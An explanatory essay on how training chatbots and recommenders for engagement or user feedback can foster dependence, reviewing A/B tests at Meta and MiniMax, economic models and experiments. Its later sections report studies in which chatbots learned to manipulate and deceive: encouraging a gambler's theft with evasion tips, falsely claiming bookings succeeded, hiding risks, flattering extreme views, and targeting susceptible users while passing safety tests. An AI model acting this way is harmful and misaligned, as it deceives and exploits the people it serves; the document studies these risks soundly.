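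A team might A/B test two versions of an assistant that answer questions equally well, but only one ends every answer by offering to do something more. If the offer brings slightly more people back the next day, that version wins, and the team may never learn that the offer was the reason. OpenAI said the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 had also looked good in A/B tests.

At Meta, the tests on character chatbots influenced the training method as well as the choice of model. Nie and colleagues switched to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm because it produced more engagement in A/B tests. They also found that training on conversations with the latest model, rather than with older ones, raised depth of use by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. A version that could send pictures without being asked raised breadth by 2.1%, though it included other improvements too. The main reward still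 came from paid annotators, but Nie and colleagues write that their models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics", which seems fair given how they chose among methods.

Version 11 raised depth by 18.2% over its predecessor, and version 14 by 11.2%, but version 12 lowered it by 2.9% and used far too many emojis. During version 12's development, the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but in only 43.7% on conversations from Meta's internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led version 12 to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now try to keep the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores a new version higher below 65%.

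In that case the A/B test worked as a safeguard, because it exposed a chatbot that the reward model scored highly but users did not like. But such a test can catch a fault only if the fault lowers engagement. If version 12 had kept people talking by making them feel guilty about leaving, it would have done better on the test. Meta's tests also last seven days, which is a short time for a habit to form, let alone for any harm from it to appear. And they compare averages, which can hide the fact that a chatbot treats a susceptible minority differently, as chatbots trained on user feedback have done in simulations.

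### What companion companies now disclose

Companies rarely publish what their companion chatbots learn from. In March 2026, Nie and colleagues called the development of conversational models "largely opaque" and named Character.ai, Chai, Talkie and Replika as products with millions of users between them.

MiniMax, which makes Talkie and its sister app Xingye, has been more open than most companies. Its undated account, *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, describes how it built a role-play model called M2-her. Until mid-2024, MiniMax judged new models mainly by A/B tests of how long people remained users, how much time they spent and how many turns their conversations lasted. Each test could take a week or more. People with a long history with a character also disliked any change in its voice, even when MiniMax thought the new model was better. They complained on social media or switched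 back, so an A/B test in such an app partly measures how attached users are to the old version.

MiniMax also found that it could not safely train on raw behaviour. Models rewarded directly for the number of turns, session duration or likes tended either to overfit to extreme content, which MiniMax describes as "controversial" or "clickbait", or to become bland and repetitive. MiniMax gives no figures, but the overfitting to extreme content matches what Pang and colleagues saw when they selected for replies. That makes their result, which rested on 200 examples and an old chatbot, rather more believable.

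MiniMax now gets its signals from a large team of paid annotators, who chat with characters inside the app as stand-ins for ordinary users. It records when they ask for another reply, what they like, how long they stay and how many turns they take. It then corrects for differences such as activity level and time of day, and discards examples whose text is poor. MiniMax trains the model on the remaining examples and stops early if the replies start to lose variety. In role-play this happens quickly, often by the second pass through the data.

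This filtering removes some of the worst incentives, but session duration is still one of the signals. MiniMax considers it a good predictor of satisfaction and the number of turns a weaker one, but doesn't explain how it measured satisfaction. Annotators' session times may also be poor evidence about compulsive use, because people who are paid to chat with characters can stop at the end of a shift and are unlikely to lose sleep by continuing.

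The aim is also still for people to come back. MiniMax noticed that conversations fell off sharply after about twenty turns, and concluded that long-term retention depends on whether the user and character can form a stable emotional connection before then. It says it works to "continuously deepen emotional bonds while providing new stimuli through exploration". Its benchmark for role-play models includes a fault called "AI Silence", which covers replies that give the user no opening to continue, so a character could lose marks for saying goodnight and letting the user go.

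## When does more use show that a user is better off?

The case for treating use as a sign of benefit is that people tend to go back to what helps them. A user knows things that no company can observe, such as how tired she is, what else she could be doing and whether yesterday's conversation was any good. If she could easily stay away but opens the app anyway, her choice is better evidence about her interests than an outsider's guess. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because they infer what someone prefers from what she chooses.

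Overriding such choices also looks paternalistic. Suppose a housebound man spends three hours a day with a companion chatbot. If a designer thinks this is too much and makes the chatbot duller so that he leaves sooner, she is putting her judgment of how he should spend his time above his own, and she may well be wrong.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down clicks and time spent, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company tracks how often people come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It also says that its goals match its users' goals, because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing.

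Helping people plausibly makes them return, but using returns to measure help assumes that people rarely come back for other reasons. Dependent users also return, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its GPT-4o model sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency.

Choice data suggest that personalisation has benefits. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than bestseller lists did, though the gains were uneven. But economists usually infer such gains from people's choices, so the estimate is weak evidence on whether those choices reflect welfare.

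### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared platforms to a host refilling a bowl of potato chips, turned the objection into a model. In their model, a user scrolls through a series of items, such as videos. Her impulsive "system 1" reacts only to the item in front of her, while her reflective "system 2" thinks ahead. If an item appeals to system 1, she goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app.

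The model has four quantities:

- Value, $\bar v$, is what an average item is worth to system 2 while she is still interested.
- Span, $q$, is the probability after each item that her interest continues.
- Moreishness, $p$, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and carries her on to the next.
- The outside option, $W$, is what she gives up by spending the time of one item on the app.

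A visit has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes $1/(1-q)$ items on average. In the second, system 1 keeps her there for another $p/(1-p)$ items, which are worth nothing to system 2 and still cost $W$ each. The expected length of a visit, $T$, and its expected net value, $S$, are therefore

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

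If the net value would be negative, system 2 does not open the app, and both are zero.

Suppose that $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, so she wants five videos, and that the platform changes only the moreishness.

| Moreishness | Videos she wants | Further videos | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
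| 0.92 | 5 | 11.5 if she came | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

Each increase in moreishness up to 0.9 lengthens the session and lowers its value to the user, so each increase would win an A/B test on session length. Just above 0.9, she quits altogether ("cold turkey"). Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user zero net value.

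More data on session length would not reveal the problem. A second app could have a span of 0.9 and a moreishness of 0.8. Its users want ten videos and watch four more, so their sessions also average fourteen, but a visit is worth 16 instead of 1. This app swaps the first app's values of $p$ and $q$, which leaves the entire distribution of session lengths unchanged, including how many visits are very short or very long.

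Moreishness can benefit a user if more gripping videos are also better videos. If the value of an item in the first app rose from 3 towards 4 as moreishness rose from 0 towards 1, the user would do best at a moreishness of about 0.55, with sessions of about six videos. At about 0.94, sessions would reach the longest she would tolerate, almost twenty videos, and she would gain nothing from them. A platform that started with dull videos and maximised session length would therefore help her until sessions reached about six videos, and then harm her.

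Sessions can also be too long even when the user isn't acting on impulse. If the most engaging content is no more moreish than the content that is best for the user, then in the model it must hold her interest for longer but be worth less per item. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. A chatbot that takes six messages to give an answer that would fit in one has the same fault. But maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

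The losses in the table depend heavily on the assumption that only system 2's gains count. The pleasure of a ninth video that the user hadn't planned to watch is therefore left out. Someone who thinks unplanned pleasures are part of a good life will find the losses too large.

### Enrichment and temptation

A platform that accepted this argument would still need to find out which videos people value. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) propose a way to do this in *Recommendation and Temptation*. They give each item two scores for each user: enrichment, its inherent value to the user, and temptation, its immediate appeal regardless of that value. They assume people choose the option with the highest weighted mixture of the two.

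Suppose that a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation 0.75 when she chooses. The following scores are invented.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Cat videos | 3 | 8 | 6.75 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, she scrolls elsewhere and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the science show, she watches it and gets 6. If it recommends the cat videos as well, she watches those instead and gets 3. An extra recommendation can therefore make her worse off, which could not happen if people always chose what was best for them. One of the three researchers kept a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* at home for four months, returned it unwatched, and finally saw the film on a fifteen-hour flight, when there was little else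 to do.

The best recommendation also depends on what the user would otherwise do. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be something that isn't tempting, or nothing at all. Anwar and colleagues note that Netflix's Reed Hastings has named sleep as one of the company's competitors. A platform that ignores the value of sleep will overestimate the benefit of a late-night recommendation.

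Anwar and colleagues separate enrichment from temptation by comparing choices with ratings. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection. If our user's ratings put 0.75 on enrichment and 0.25 on temptation, cat videos would get a rating score of 4.25, compared with their choice score of 6.75. If we knew the weights behind both scores, we could solve two equations to recover the enrichment of 3 and the temptation of 8. In practice the platform knows neither weight and sees only which option won, so the method searches for the weights and scores that best fit many users' choices and ratings. The method also needs a survey asking how much people get from their time away from the platform.

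The method did better than four simpler recommenders in simulations with 1,000 artificial users. Anwar and colleagues also tested it on MovieLens, a collection of real film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, but ratings can be impulsive too. Users of Meta's assistant, for example, tended to leave hearts when saying goodbye. The MovieLens test shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, not whether they do.

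Anwar and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that every recommender serves either a person's impulses or her considered wishes, so leaving things as they are is also a choice between the two. They suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and an engagement-based one, and expect that users would always choose theirs. This prediction follows from their model, in which the reflective self makes that decision. Real users might choose differently, but a company could easily test this by offering the choice.

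### Are returns better evidence than long sessions?

In the two-selves model, return visits are better evidence of benefit than session length, because system 2 decides whether to open the app. A visit therefore shows that the user expects a positive net value, which a long session does not show by itself. But a visit doesn't show how large that value is. For example, the user in the first table keeps returning while the value of a visit falls from 10 to 1. The two measures can also favour different systems in practice, as with the Chai labels, where the one that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least.

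Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, develop the case for returns. They were researchers at Meta, and they allow for the fact that people also open apps on impulse. Each past session can prompt later visits in two ways. A gripping session creates an urge to return that fades quickly, while a useful session gives a reason to return that lasts. The rate at which a user arrives at time $t$ is

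$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[ a_1(t')\, b_1 e^{-b_1 (t-t')} + a_2(t')\, b_2 e^{-b_2 (t-t')} \right],$$

where $\mu$ is a constant base rate and the sum runs over her past sessions, at times $t'$. The numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ are how many further visits a session prompts through impulse and through usefulness, and they depend on what she saw. The numbers $b_1$ and $b_2$ set how quickly the two effects fade. The crucial assumption is that $b_1$ is larger than $b_2$, so that impulse fades faster.

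Suppose that the impulsive effect halves every three hours and the useful effect halves every week. After a day, the impulsive effect has fallen to 1/256 of its initial strength, while the useful effect is still at 91%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough visits and some conditions on the data, a platform can use people's sessions and arrival times to estimate each effect separately. It can then recommend items linked to the useful effect. On artificial data, this gave users much more value than maximising engagement did.

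If this is right, how soon people return matters less than whether they are still returning weeks later. Kuaishou's RLUR gives a return after two hours a better score than one after six. In this model, impulse has the most influence in those first few hours. It affects day-thirty retention less than return time or next-day retention.

The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but calling the slow effect "utility" assumes that lasting reasons to return are reflective, and dependence can last without being reflective. Ben has opened his companion app every night for months, against his own resolutions. If each night's conversation strengthens his urge to return, and the effect lasts for weeks, the method will count that effect as utility and recommend more of the same. If he returns regardless of what the app shows him, the method will attribute his visits to the base rate $\mu$,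 and they will not show what is good for him. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour.

Even a user who thinks carefully before returning to an app can be worse off than before they started using it. Suppose an ordinary evening was worth 8 to Ben before he installed the app. After a year of cancelled plans, his friends have stopped calling, so an evening is now worth 3 without the app and 5 with it. Opening the app is now the sensible choice, but he is worse off than before he installed it. In the two-selves model, $W$ has fallen, which makes each visit look more valuable. Ben's return shows that the app is better than his current alternatives, which the app may have helped make worse.

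### How large is the gap?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) gives some evidence from an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers recruited Android users through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and installed an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants answered four surveys, three weeks apart, and the researchers randomly assigned each of two treatments separately.

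One treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39% relative to the control group. After the payments stopped, it remained 19 minutes a day lower for three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the next three. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit formation, meaning that using an app today increases demand for it tomorrow. The method in *System-2 Recommenders* would tend to misclassify a habit that takes weeks to fade as lasting usefulness.

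Participants predicted this persistence quite accurately, but they hardly cut down in preparation during the three weeks between hearing about the payments and starting to receive them. They reduced their use by only 12% of what the economists' model predicts for people who fully take habits into account, and may not have reduced it at all. People can apparently know that today's use will make tomorrow's harder to resist and still not act on it.

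The other treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks. This weakens the charge of paternalism, because these people chose in advance to restrict their own later choices. Some may have set limits to please the researchers, but that is less likely given that they kept them for twelve weeks.

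Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, meaning using an app more than one would have chosen in advance, cause 31% of use, or about 48 minutes a day. This is larger than the measured 22 minutes because it comes from a long-run model in which each extra minute today also creates a habit that adds minutes later. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits decay. The 31% is a share of minutes, so it doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicted. The researchers add that the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, that the volunteers were not representative of American adults, and that people set their limits with guidance in the surveys, which probably made the limits more effective.

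Newer figures add little independent support. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) attributes about one-third of social media use to digital addiction, but it appears to draw on the same experiment. A smaller, earlier experiment by Hoong also found signs of substantial self-control problems. Neither the brief nor Hoong's experiment covers chatbots.

The effects on welfare were less clear than the effects on use. Both treatments lowered scores on a smartphone addiction questionnaire. People reported, for example, losing less sleep to their phones. The payments also improved an overall index of well-being, mainly because people could concentrate better. But changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment's evidence that people use these apps more than they intend is therefore stronger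 than its evidence that the extra use makes them unhappy.

Researchers can also measure the gap by changing what people see. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment on Twitter by Milli and colleagues, who compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with tweets selected by stated preferences, such as whom users chose to follow. People were more satisfied with the political tweets selected by stated preferences and felt less negative emotion after reading them. The engagement-based selection also contained more antisocial content. These results concern the quality of what people read, so they don't show how much of their time on Twitter people would rather have spent elsewhere.

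### Data that would tell Anna from Ben

Anna and Ben leave the same log, but Anna is happy with how she spends her evenings, while Ben wants to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how worthwhile a session was and comparing their answers with its length. This would distinguish the two apps whose sessions both averaged fourteen videos. In the better app, a session's net value keeps rising with its length. In the worse one, net value rises up to about nine videos, then falls, and is negative from twenty-two onwards. Platforms that use surveys in ranking could make this comparison with answers they already have.

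A company could also ask people how much they want to use the app and subtract that from how much they actually use it. The difference averages four videos in the better app and nine in the worse one. The difference would be a poor target by itself, because people who never open the app have no unwanted use.

Attendance is another check. In a numerical example from Kleinberg and colleagues, people differ in what else they could be doing. Their formulas imply that raising moreishness from 0.5 to 0.7 lengthens the average visit from 3 items to 4.3 but reduces the share of people who visit from 80% to about 38%. Longer sessions among fewer users are therefore a warning sign. But this check would miss somebody like Ben, who keeps turning up.

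We can learn more about why people are staying by interrupting them. If a prompt to take a break makes many people leave at once, they were probably continuing on impulse. Autoplay does the opposite by removing a stopping point. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more likely to keep people watching on impulse. ChatGPT began showing break reminders during long sessions in August 2025. If OpenAI randomised when the reminders appeared, people's responses could help distinguish long sessions they wanted from ones they had drifted into, although a dependent user may still press "keep chatting".

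A better test for Ben is to offer the choice earlier in the day. At four in the afternoon, the app could let users set a firm closing time for that night. Ben might choose half past eleven and Anna might ignore the offer, although both would have talked until one. A single refusal wouldn't prove that a user is content, since users may underestimate how long they will stay. In *Digital Addiction*, people without the limits repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 4% on average. But if more users set closing times each time the company made its chatbot more engaging, that would be strong evidence that the extra use was unwanted.

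None of this would detect whether the app has made the rest of Ben's life so much worse that returning has become his best option. That requires comparing how he is doing with how he would have done without the app. Uğurel and Yabe point out that nobody can observe this for an individual, and they turned to simulation partly because withholding recommendations at scale raises ethical and commercial problems. Researchers can still estimate the average effect by randomly assigning consenting volunteers to use an app less, as *Digital Addiction* did. To detect damage to friendships, they would have to follow people long enough to see whether the friendships recover.

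## How can rewarding use produce dependence that nobody asked for?

The argument that rewarding use can make people dependent, even if nobody intends it, runs as follows:

1. Using a product today changes how much a person needs it tomorrow.
2. The system's choices affect that change.
3. People who need a product more use it more, and the reward counts tomorrow's use.
4. A good enough optimiser will therefore favour choices that raise need, unless those choices cost more use than they bring.

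Training can produce dependence without the system having any concept of it, because training only has to keep whatever was followed by more use. Rewarding use does not necessarily lead to dependence, since making a product better also raises use and may be easier for an optimiser to achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against assuming that all online content is addictive.

### Ten days under two policies

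An invented example shows how use can rise while welfare falls. Let *h* stand for a user's dependence, from 0 to 1. The chance that she visits on a given day is 0.5 + 0.3*h*, and each visit adds 1 − 2*h* to her welfare. A visit therefore helps her when *h* is below 0.5 and harms her when it is above 0.5.

Policy A keeps *h* at 0.1. The daily chance of a visit is 0.53, so the expected number of visits over ten days is 5.3. Each visit is worth 0.8, for an expected total of 4.24.

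Policy B starts at the same point but raises *h* by 0.1 a day until it reaches 0.8, then holds it there.

| Day | Dependence *h* | Chance of a visit | Welfare per visit | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.424 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.4 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.2 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.68 | −0.2 | −0.136 |
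| 7 | 0.7 | 0.71 | −0.4 | −0.284 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.74 | −0.6 | −0.444 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.74 | −0.6 | −0.444 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.74 | −0.6 | −0.444 |
| Total | | 6.56 | | −0.63 |

Policy B gets 24% more visits, so it scores higher on a reward based on visits. It would also score higher in a seven-day test, by 4.34 visits to 3.71. After seven days the user is still 0.70 better off than if she had never visited, so even a survey on whether the app had done her good that week might look encouraging. Her total doesn't turn negative until day nine.

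The size of the harm depends on the numbers chosen. If welfare per visit were 1 − *h*, B would yield 2.96 and A 4.77, so B would still produce positive welfare, but less than A. The reward would rank the policies the same way in both cases because it doesn't include welfare.

### The habit stock

The dependence in this example is a simple version of an older idea in economics. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a stock *S* that past consumption builds up and that fades with time. Leaving aside what people spend on speeding up the fading, the stock changes at the rate

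$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c - \delta S,$$

where *c* is current consumption and δ is the rate of fading. If the stock fades by 10% a day, somebody who uses an app for an hour a day ends up with a stock of ten hours. At two hours a day it would be twenty.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. This requires that a larger stock of past consumption make further consumption more attractive, by enough to outweigh its growing future drawbacks. If the addiction is harmful, a larger stock also makes the same amount of consumption less satisfying, which is known as tolerance. But some addictions in their sense are beneficial, and their examples of addictions include music, jogging and religion. A language app that becomes more enjoyable as the learner improves would make further use more attractive without harming anyone.

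Strong addictions in this theory have a tipping point. Below a certain stock of past consumption, a person's consumption falls to zero, and above it, consumption rises to a high level and stays there. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke or use cocaine lightly. If an app worked the same way, a small change that pushed some users over the tipping point could have a large and lasting effect on them while hardly affecting others.

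The people in Becker and Murphy's model foresee all this and choose it anyway, so Ben's nightly visits would be the best choice for him. The evidence for such foresight is mixed. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds the earlier support for the theory very fragile, although its own test shows that people buy fewer cigarettes when a tax increase is coming. Smokers apparently look ahead to some extent. The participants in *Digital Addiction* did too, but they barely acted on what they foresaw.

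### Can a chatbot's manner create need?

The second premise had little experimental support until *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reported a four-week randomised trial. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and found a direction in its internal activity that made the model behave more like someone seeking a relationship, with jokes, claims of feelings and signs of personal interest. They added or subtracted different amounts of this direction to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

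The trial separated liking an experience from wanting to continue it. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But the warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew slightly over the month. Their users were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

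Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. They estimate one additional person for every 11 when the warm version discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed politics.

This is good evidence that design affects attachment, but it doesn't show dependence. Sadness when a conversation ends is a mild symptom, and it rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They also talked to it on a fixed schedule, so we don't know whether those who wanted it more would have used it more.

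The warmest version produced less attachment than the moderately warm one. Training that rewards attachment would therefore favour the most effective level of clinginess rather than the highest. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 on their scale, where 0 is the unaltered Llama and the strongest effects came at 0.5.

### How far ahead does the reward look?

Creating need often costs something at first. Suppose that each rise of 0.1 in *h* costs 0.05 visits on the day it happens, because a pleading message puts some people off. If the rise is permanent, it brings 0.03 extra visits on every later day, so it pays for itself after two days. A system that discounts by a factor γ per day values those later visits at

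$$0.03 \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.5 this comes to 0.03, which is less than the loss. With γ = 0.95 it comes to 0.57, more than eleven times the loss. RLUR counts return times over many sessions, which is a long enough period to reward such a trade, while Chai's continuation label covers only the next few messages, which is too short.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case, in which a person's evaluations depend on a state of mind that the system can change. In one example, a user hates conspiracy theories and would rate the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

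Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two states of mind, whom the system can permanently move from one to the other. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. The ten-day example has the same structure, since a highly dependent user visits with probability 0.74 instead of 0.53. Real habits fade, though, so a real system might have to keep renewing them.

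Counting rewards over a longer horizon can also remove a bad incentive. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces the user's trust, and that loss affects the reward only if the system counts later visits. But Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people. They also compare eight objectives, including one that judges everything by the person's original wishes. Each objective either can still reward unwanted influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

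A short horizon may not prevent attachment, because the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial were already more engaging in the first conversation. A company that chose its chatbot by ratings of single conversations would tend to pick a warm one, and greater attachment would follow as a side effect, without the system giving up anything in the present to increase later use.

A short-sighted reward also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a simple game. In each round, a learner can give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should never make this trade, and learners trained in the ordinary way didn't. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst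 fifth with copies of the best. These learners often made the trade, because those that had made it earlier were collecting the extra points and so got copied.

This resembles a company that trains each chatbot on immediate reactions and then keeps whichever version does best in a retention test. The selection favours effects that build up over weeks, even though the training rewards only the response to each message. Krueger and colleagues largely stopped the behaviour in the game by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's sacrifice went to others, but this did not work well in their simulated news recommender.

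### Users who leave and users who fill the log

Users who feel worse after each visit may quit, which should reduce policy B's lead over A. Suppose that from day six, when visits start to do harm, each user has some daily chance of leaving for good. Over the ten days, B loses its lead only if that chance reaches about 14%, at which more than half of its users would leave by day ten. Over a hundred days, 1% a day is enough. Departures therefore discourage harm much more when a company measures use over months than when it runs a week-long test.

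Companies have less reason to avoid creating dependence if dependence itself makes leaving difficult. Competition may not prevent it either. Ichihashi and Kim (2023), in *Addictive Platforms*, model companies that can make a service more addictive, which lowers the benefit of joining but makes each further minute more attractive to those who have joined. When attention is scarce, more competition can make platforms more addictive, since each gains by taking time from the others. In the same model, limiting how much people use a platform can make it less addictive and its users better off.

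The users who remain also have an unequal influence on training. Imagine an app with 100 users, where five send 200 messages a day each and the other 95 send 10 each. The five send 1,000 messages a day in total, and the rest send 950. A typical user sends 10 messages a day, but the senders of messages picked at random from the log average about 107. A reward model that treats every message equally will learn more from the five heavy users than from everybody else. Somebody who tries the app once and dislikes it contributes only a handful of examples.

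Such extremes exist. Some participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months.

This imbalance can reinforce itself. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, users who like what they see return more often and so supply more of the data. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers built this mechanism into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how common the effect is. But if a companion app learned mainly from people like Ben and gradually lost people who wanted shorter conversations, its own measures could keep improving. Kuaishou's separate policies for more and less active users would partly counteract this.

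### Training a chatbot on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would teach a chatbot to find and exploit people's weaknesses. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

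The chatbot faced about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
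| Advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | The user reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her how to avoid getting caught. Harmful behaviour also increased when Williams and colleagues trained Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

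In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users sensible and only a few "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot had notes on each user's character that hinted at whether the user was gameable, for example by describing the person as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the rest properly.

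So few gameable users could matter because the chatbot can tell them apart from other users. If it had to treat everyone alike, a harmful reply would increase total reward only if each gameable user rewarded it at least 49 times as strongly as each other user penalised it. A chatbot that can distinguish the two groups can give harmful replies only to gameable users, and so gain their rewards without incurring the other users' penalties.

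The clue could be unrelated to gullibility. In further runs with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. When opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to identify gameable users from the conversation itself, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with the others.

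Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. When the chatbot handled bookings, the filter stopped it from lying about them, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The researchers had explicitly told the filter that hiding errors was a form of deception.

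Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users, scores did not differ from before training. Adding safety examples improved the test scores of chatbots that still behaved harmfully in therapy. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. Such written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

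### How much simulated users can tell us

The experiment shows that fairly simple training can produce a model that identifies a small group of susceptible users and treats them differently. It doesn't show dependence developing, because each simulated user appears in one short conversation, forms no habits, and never decides whether to return. The setup also rewarded bad behaviour, since the booking tool always failed and users in the advice setting who did the harmful thing always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic and say they wanted to show what can emerge, not how often it does.

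Later work gives reasons to doubt results from simulated users in particular. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users flatter the chatbot more than real people do and seek a relationship with it more from the start. In real conversations, flattery from either the user or the chatbot led to more from the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot became less so. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how easily people are won over, while missing how flattery can build up in a real conversation.

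There is better evidence that real people reward manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave chatbot advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful, so a reward based on those ratings would have favoured the manipulative advice. But the researchers gave the advisers their objective, so the experiment doesn't show that training on ratings would have produced the same behaviour. The paper also describes a study of 10,101 participants, which found that how often a model tries to manipulate people is a poor guide to how well it succeeds. Williams and colleagues mostly report counts of harmful replies, which may therefore be a poor measure of how much harm those replies would do.

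Newer tests also follow longer conversations. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a language model plays a user who grows more attached to the chatbot, first expressing appreciation, then a sense of connection, and eventually treating it as one of the most important relationships in their life. A test like this could catch a chatbot that sets sensible limits early and drops them later. It might still miss a chatbot that targets only a narrow group of users, such as people who like red.

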